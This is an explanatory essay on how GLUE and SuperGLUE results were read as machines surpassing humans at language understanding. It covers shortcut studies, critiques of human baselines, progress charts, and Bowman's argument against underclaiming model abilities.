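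In a September 2019 talk, *Task-Independent Language Understanding*, Bowman also warned against being "too quick to trust any one analysis study" of what a model knows. He cited a project in which he and his colleagues tested whether BERT knows where words like "any" can appear. English allows "I see kids who are not eating any cookies" but not "I see any kids who are not eating cookies". When they trained BERT to judge such sentences and asked only which of two it rated higher, its knowledge looked perfect. When they used its original word-guessing ability without further training, it did better than chance but not especially well. Other methods gave results in between. A bad score on HANS therefore shows that BERT fails in that setting, but not that it would fail in others.

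In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller criticized hype that described language models as understanding language. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language, without any link to what the words are about, has no way to learn meaning, whatever its benchmark score. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate one of them. The imitation fails when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks for help, because the octopus has never encountered the things the words refer to.

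If Bender and Koller are right, even a perfect GLUE score would not show that pretraining had taught a model to understand English. Their argument applies less neatly to the systems on the leaderboard, which were fine-tuned on labels marking which sentences imply which, and those labels carry some information about meaning. Bender and Koller disagree far more with the headline writers than with Bowman, whose claim that BERT had learned "something substantial about language" is compatible with much of what they wrote, because grammar is part of language.

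### How newer models do

The failure that HANS exposed in BERT has largely disappeared. Min and colleagues gave the test to OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions and no fine-tuning, and it scored 82 percent, between the Mechanical Turk workers' 76 percent and the linguists' 97. GPT-4o dates from 2024. HANS scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, but those models are much stronger in general and would probably do better. HANS has also been public since 2019, so newer models' pretraining data may include its sentences.

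Fine-tuning on MNLI does not always produce the shortcut either. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that DeBERTa-v3, a later Microsoft model trained on MNLI, scored 98.5 percent on HANS's word-overlap items. Size alone may not explain the improvement. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment by Si and colleagues in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a far smaller model, after both were fine-tuned on MNLI.

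The shortcuts in MNLI itself are still there. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the test sentences and measured how much of its lead over guessing each of eight large language models kept. Guessing scores 33 percent on MNLI, so a model that fell from 90 to 67 percent would keep about 60 percent of its lead. The seven models that answer directly kept 36 to 70 percent of their lead on MNLI and 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, a similar test that people wrote to fool strong models.

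One possible explanation was that the models had memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. The researchers found no link between how much of the text had appeared in pretraining data and how well models performed without nouns. They also collected 368 new items that could not have been in any model's training data, some in MNLI's style and some written to avoid its known clues. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. When the researchers instead removed small words such as "not", that advantage reversed, as one would expect if those words were clues to the answers.

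This is good evidence that MNLI, and therefore the GLUE average, has always rewarded the use of clues as well as understanding. It is weaker evidence that the models depend on clues, because a system that uses them when the nouns are missing may not need them when it can read the whole sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the results are more informative about the benchmark than about the models.

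MT-DNN's half-point win is also small compared with the gap between GPT-4o's two MNLI scores on intact sentences. The model scored 81.5 percent in this experiment and 91 in that of Min and colleagues, who wrote their own instructions for it. Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasons before answering, scored 72 on intact MNLI sentences and 78 on those from ANLI, which was designed to be harder. Without nouns, it kept about as much of its lead on MNLI as on ANLI. These results come from a single model and 400 items per test, but they suggest that some newer systems' low MNLI scores may be due more to the test's labels than to the difficulty of its sentences.

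## How the result was used in later accounts of AI progress

The 2019 result convinced the researchers who ran GLUE that they needed a new test. Wang and colleagues wrote that systems had passed "the level of non-expert humans", which left little room to measure further improvement. They launched SuperGLUE about ten weeks after MT-DNN's win.

### The same result on SuperGLUE

To find harder tasks, they asked other researchers for proposals and received about 30. They tried the suitable ones on BERT and on people, and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. They had to exclude most of the submissions because BERT already did at least as well as a majority vote of crowdworkers, according to Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*

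Eight tasks remained, two of them from GLUE (RTE and a new version of the pronoun puzzles). Several others require reading a whole paragraph. In one item, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party, one of them is sick, and in the end all five come. The system must judge possible answers to the question of whether the sick friend recovered. "Reading comprehension" is therefore a fairer description of SuperGLUE than of GLUE.

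When SuperGLUE launched, BERT with extra training on related data scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. Some of that 18.3-point gap arose because the designers kept the tasks on which BERT trailed people. A newer model with different weaknesses was likely to close part of it quickly. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expected the gap to be "challenging to close".

The gap closed in less than 17 months. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that DeBERTa, a BERT-style model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had scored 89.9. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, scored 90.3. Both scores were above the human score, which a Google system called T5 + Meena had also passed.

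Microsoft called the ensemble's half-point lead over humans "a decent margin". MT-DNN had led by the same amount on GLUE, and the single model led by 0.1. The human scores on six of SuperGLUE's datasets, two of which don't count toward the average, came from samples of 100 items each. On one of the six, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, people scored 89. One more right answer there would have raised the human average to 89.9, the same as the single model's score.

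Near the end of the post, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI", a larger goal than "understanding natural language", which was the goal in its 2019 post. In the next sentence, it wrote that the model was "by no means" reaching human-level intelligence in language understanding. It explained that people can use what they learned from other tasks to solve a new one with few or no examples.

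VentureBeat reported the milestone and put the caveat much earlier in its story than Microsoft had in its post. It also reported that many of the humans were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who earned an average of $23.75 an hour and had a short training phase. None of the 2019 news stories about GLUE had been as clear about who the humans were. Bowman told VentureBeat that the achievement reflected real innovations in machine learning, but that there was "no reason to believe" SuperGLUE could detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin. No successor to SuperGLUE was coming in the near term.

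Bowman treated models passing the human score as a fact about the test, and many other tests have since stopped separating the best models well. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found this problem in nearly half of the 60 language model benchmarks it examined. Older benchmarks were more likely to have it, and those curated by experts held up better. Keeping the test data private, as GLUE did with its answers, made no clear difference. Neither did a benchmark's popularity, measured by citations, once the researchers accounted for age.

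### Charts of machines overtaking people

Since 2021, the GLUE result has also reached readers as a line on a chart. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew one line for each of several well-known tests, including GLUE. They put the human score at 0 and the first system's score at −1, so that tests with different scoring rules could share an axis. Every later score *X* then becomes

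(*X* − human score) / |first score − human score|.

For GLUE, the denominator is 17.1, the difference between the human score of 87.1 and the first score of 70.0. BERT's 80.5 becomes −0.39 and MT-DNN's 87.6 becomes 0.03, just above the human level of 0. If the human score were 88.3, as corrected for QQP, MT-DNN would be at −0.04 and the line would cross the human level about a month later. The steep climb before the crossing would look almost the same. A chart like this is therefore better evidence of how fast systems improved on a test than of whether they had overtaken people.

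Kiela and colleagues used the chart to argue for replacing fixed tests with Dynabench, a website where people write examples to fool a current model and other people check them. They did not offer the chart as proof that machines understood language, and they warned that models with scores that were superhuman "according to the narrow criteria used to define human performance" still failed on simple examples.

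Others soon used the chart without that argument. In Contextual AI's 2023 post *Plotting Progress in AI*, Kiela and three colleagues wrote that scientists and publications, including the journal *Science*, had used it as a quick way to show accelerating progress. They considered it "hopelessly outdated" and drew a new version with SuperGLUE and other language tests. They also wrote that systems had caught up on SuperGLUE "even faster" than on GLUE, but judging by the dates on which systems passed the human scores, SuperGLUE took longer, at nearly 17 months compared with nearly 14 for GLUE.

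General readers are most likely to have seen the chart in Max Roser's article *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2022). Roser wrote that AI systems "are now beating humans in tests in all these domains", which ranged from handwriting recognition to language understanding. He limited this claim to tests and added that performance outside them was mixed. In an endnote, he pointed out that how steeply a line climbs depends partly on when researchers start measuring. The line for language understanding would look much less steep if they had begun testing it much earlier.

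He was less careful in describing the people who took the test. He explained that a score above zero means the system got more points than "the humans who did the same test", but on GLUE those people had answered only samples of most of the tasks.

Our World in Data's later version of the chart, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, replaces the names of tests with abilities. GLUE becomes "Language understanding" and SuperGLUE becomes "Nuanced language interpretation". The notes explain which test is behind each label, but a reader who sees only the chart sees "language understanding" rise above "human performance". This is close to the claim that critics corrected in the SQuAD headlines of 2018, though here it comes from the chart's labels.

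| Account | Name for what the test measures | Description of the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | "language understanding" | "non-expert humans" |
| Microsoft, 2021 | "natural language understanding" | "human performance"; "human baseline" |
| VentureBeat, 2021 | "language understanding challenges" | Crowdworkers, with their pay and training |
| Kiela and colleagues, 2021 | "benchmark tasks" | "narrow criteria used to define human performance" |
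| Our World in Data, 2022 | "language understanding" | "the humans who did the same test" |
| Our World in Data, chart with data to 2023 | "Language understanding"; "Nuanced language interpretation" | "Human performance" |

Roser's article then reports an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of a 50 percent chance that AI able to transform the world will exist by 2040. Cotra based this on trends in the computing power used for training, so GLUE scores played no direct part in it. The chart still makes the forecast easier to believe, because readers have just seen AI pass human level on one test after another. When the World Economic Forum (2022) republished the article, its summary said that such a system "will likely" exist by 2040 and presented this as Roser's own prediction rather than Cotra's.

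Stanford University tracks the state of AI in an annual report, the AI Index. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a member of the Index team listed SuperGLUE among some 50 benchmarks the team had checked for year-on-year progress. Most showed minimal improvement in 2022, and the team left some out of the report for that reason. According to Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, the 2025 edition still compared AI with humans on eight tests, including one labelled "English language understanding" that is almost certainly SuperGLUE. A test can stay on such a chart for years after it stops being useful for distinguishing between good systems, because AI scores on it remain above the human level.

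Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also has a section comparing benchmarks with human performance. Under language understanding, however, its table of contents lists MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on many academic subjects. Moving to harder tests gives a better picture of current progress, but it also changes what "language understanding" means from one edition to another.

### Benchmarks as a warning

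Other researchers took GLUE as an example of how benchmarks mislead. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compared it to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but its rooms have arbitrary themes such as carrots or things found on a wall. The paper argued that GLUE's tasks are similarly arbitrary because they were not derived from a theory of what understanding requires, and that they leave out pragmatics, the study of what people mean beyond their literal words.

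They also objected that GLUE mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Knowledge of English is fairly self-contained, but knowledge of the world has no limit, so no list of tasks could cover it. An average across tasks also has no clear meaning. They quoted the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80 percent accuracy might be enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat.

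One piece of their evidence seems to be about SuperGLUE, not GLUE. They wrote that GLUE's designers had chosen from 30 proposals using practical criteria such as licensing and format, but the number and wording match Wang and colleagues' account of how they chose the tasks for SuperGLUE. The mistake does little harm to the argument, since GLUE was also assembled from existing datasets.

Raji and colleagues thought people distort benchmarks most in marketing, and gave Microsoft's sentence about "general AI" as their example. They did not quote the caveat that followed it. But the same post promised that DeBERTa would go into a model supporting products such as Bing and Office, so they had reason to worry that readers would judge those products by the score. They proposed using benchmarks only for narrow, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's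 errors.

Bowman commented on drafts of that paper, but he and Dahl had more hope for general tests. They agreed that evaluation of language understanding "is broken", and noted that systems had reached or come close to the human score on all nine GLUE tasks while still failing simple examples. They thought better data could fix much of this. In their view, a good benchmark should test the full range of skills a task requires, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect small differences, and not reward systems for social prejudice.

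On reliable labels, they cited a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found about 20 percent of items across several datasets like MNLI and RTE were significantly ambiguous. If people split 60 to 40 on each of those items, as in the burrito example, a model that always predicted the more common answer would score about 6 points higher than the crowdworkers' majority vote. Real models don't predict that well, and people were still ahead on MNLI and RTE in May 2019. But 6 points on one task would add about 0.7 to the GLUE average, which is more than MT-DNN's winning margin.

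Benchmarks need more test items as systems improve. Detecting a rise from 80 to 81 percent accuracy takes a few thousand items, according to Bowman and Dahl. A rise from 98 to 98.1 percent removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items.

By 2023, when Tedeschi and colleagues reviewed claims of superhuman performance, the human baseline had fallen to 23rd place on the GLUE leaderboard and 8th on SuperGLUE's. Many of their objections concerned the people whose scores set those baselines. On ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE task that uses news articles, workers had earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On MultiRC, another SuperGLUE task, the human score came from four people whose pay was not reported. The best of the five leading systems beat them by 7.8 points, the largest lead on any task.

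Some of the official answers were also wrong. In one MultiRC item about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "yes". As with QQP, a trained system may gain points on such items that a careful reader would lose.

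Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was "no real evidence" of superhuman performance. They also acknowledged that, without better experiments, nobody could claim that people were still ahead. A badly measured human score may be too high as well as too low, which limits what their criticism can establish. They recommended training and paying participants properly and publishing each person's answers, so that others could calculate the human score in different ways. Reporting standards have since adopted some of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for instance, asks developers to report how much time and which resources their human participants had, or to explain why there is no human baseline.

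### The case against underclaiming

After two years of warning against reading too much into GLUE, Bowman argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers had become so wary of hype that they often described the best systems as weaker than they were.

One of his examples involves SQuAD. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that small additions to a passage could fool question-answering systems but not people. The best system in their study scored 81 on ordinary questions and 39 on one set of altered ones. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 and 69. Researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Tal Linzen, one of the creators of HANS, did so in an award-winning 2020 paper.

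Bowman also took a random sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained models. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. A reader of this research would therefore compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones. On SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, for example, BERT did slightly worse than a system that always gives the same answer, while DeBERTa got 96 percent right.

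Quanta Magazine's 2019 feature has a mild form of this problem, because its two halves were partly about different machines. The ones that beat humans in its headline were the newest on the leaderboard, but the ones that failed HANS were older. The gap was less than a year, though, and nobody had shown that the newer systems were free of the weakness.

Bowman raised a separate objection to tests such as those on Dynabench. The model that people set out to fool will score zero by design, and similar models will also do badly, however capable they are. Because people disagree about some items, researchers could even build a test on which a careful person scores zero. Bowman therefore asked researchers who report a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick that model.

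He worried mainly about what happens when outsiders notice the difference. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist it doesn't understand language. The company may then ignore them when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased. People who underestimate current systems will also be less prepared for the effects of stronger ones. He did not want to excuse hype, which he thought was probably worst in company publicity and the media.

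The argument works best against claims about what models can do, because those claims go out of date. It has less force against Raji and colleagues, whose main point was that GLUE covers only part of language understanding, since a better model doesn't change what is in the test. Bowman cited their paper himself when he called for better evaluation.

In May 2023, Tedeschi and colleagues made a claim that quickly became outdated: they set ChatGPT aside as irrelevant to their study because it was "still far from human-level" on these tests. It had scored 58 percent on a two-choice task about cause and effect on which people scored 100. But ChatGPT had not been trained on that task, while the leading systems had been fine-tuned. The ability to work without such training was close to the one Microsoft had said DeBERTa lacked, and it mattered more for later progress than a slightly higher SuperGLUE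 score.

Roser wrote in December 2022 that AI systems could not yet produce long, coherent texts. The leading models of 2026 do so routinely, and they also answer open questions about long documents and write working software, usually from instructions alone. Much of this ability comes from pretraining on ordinary text, the method behind BERT and GPT. So the doubts of 2019, though accurate about the systems then on the leaderboard, were a poor guide to how far the method could go. The headlines about machines that read better than people sound more plausible now, but they did not describe MT-DNN, which could give only a label or a number, and only on tasks it had been trained on.
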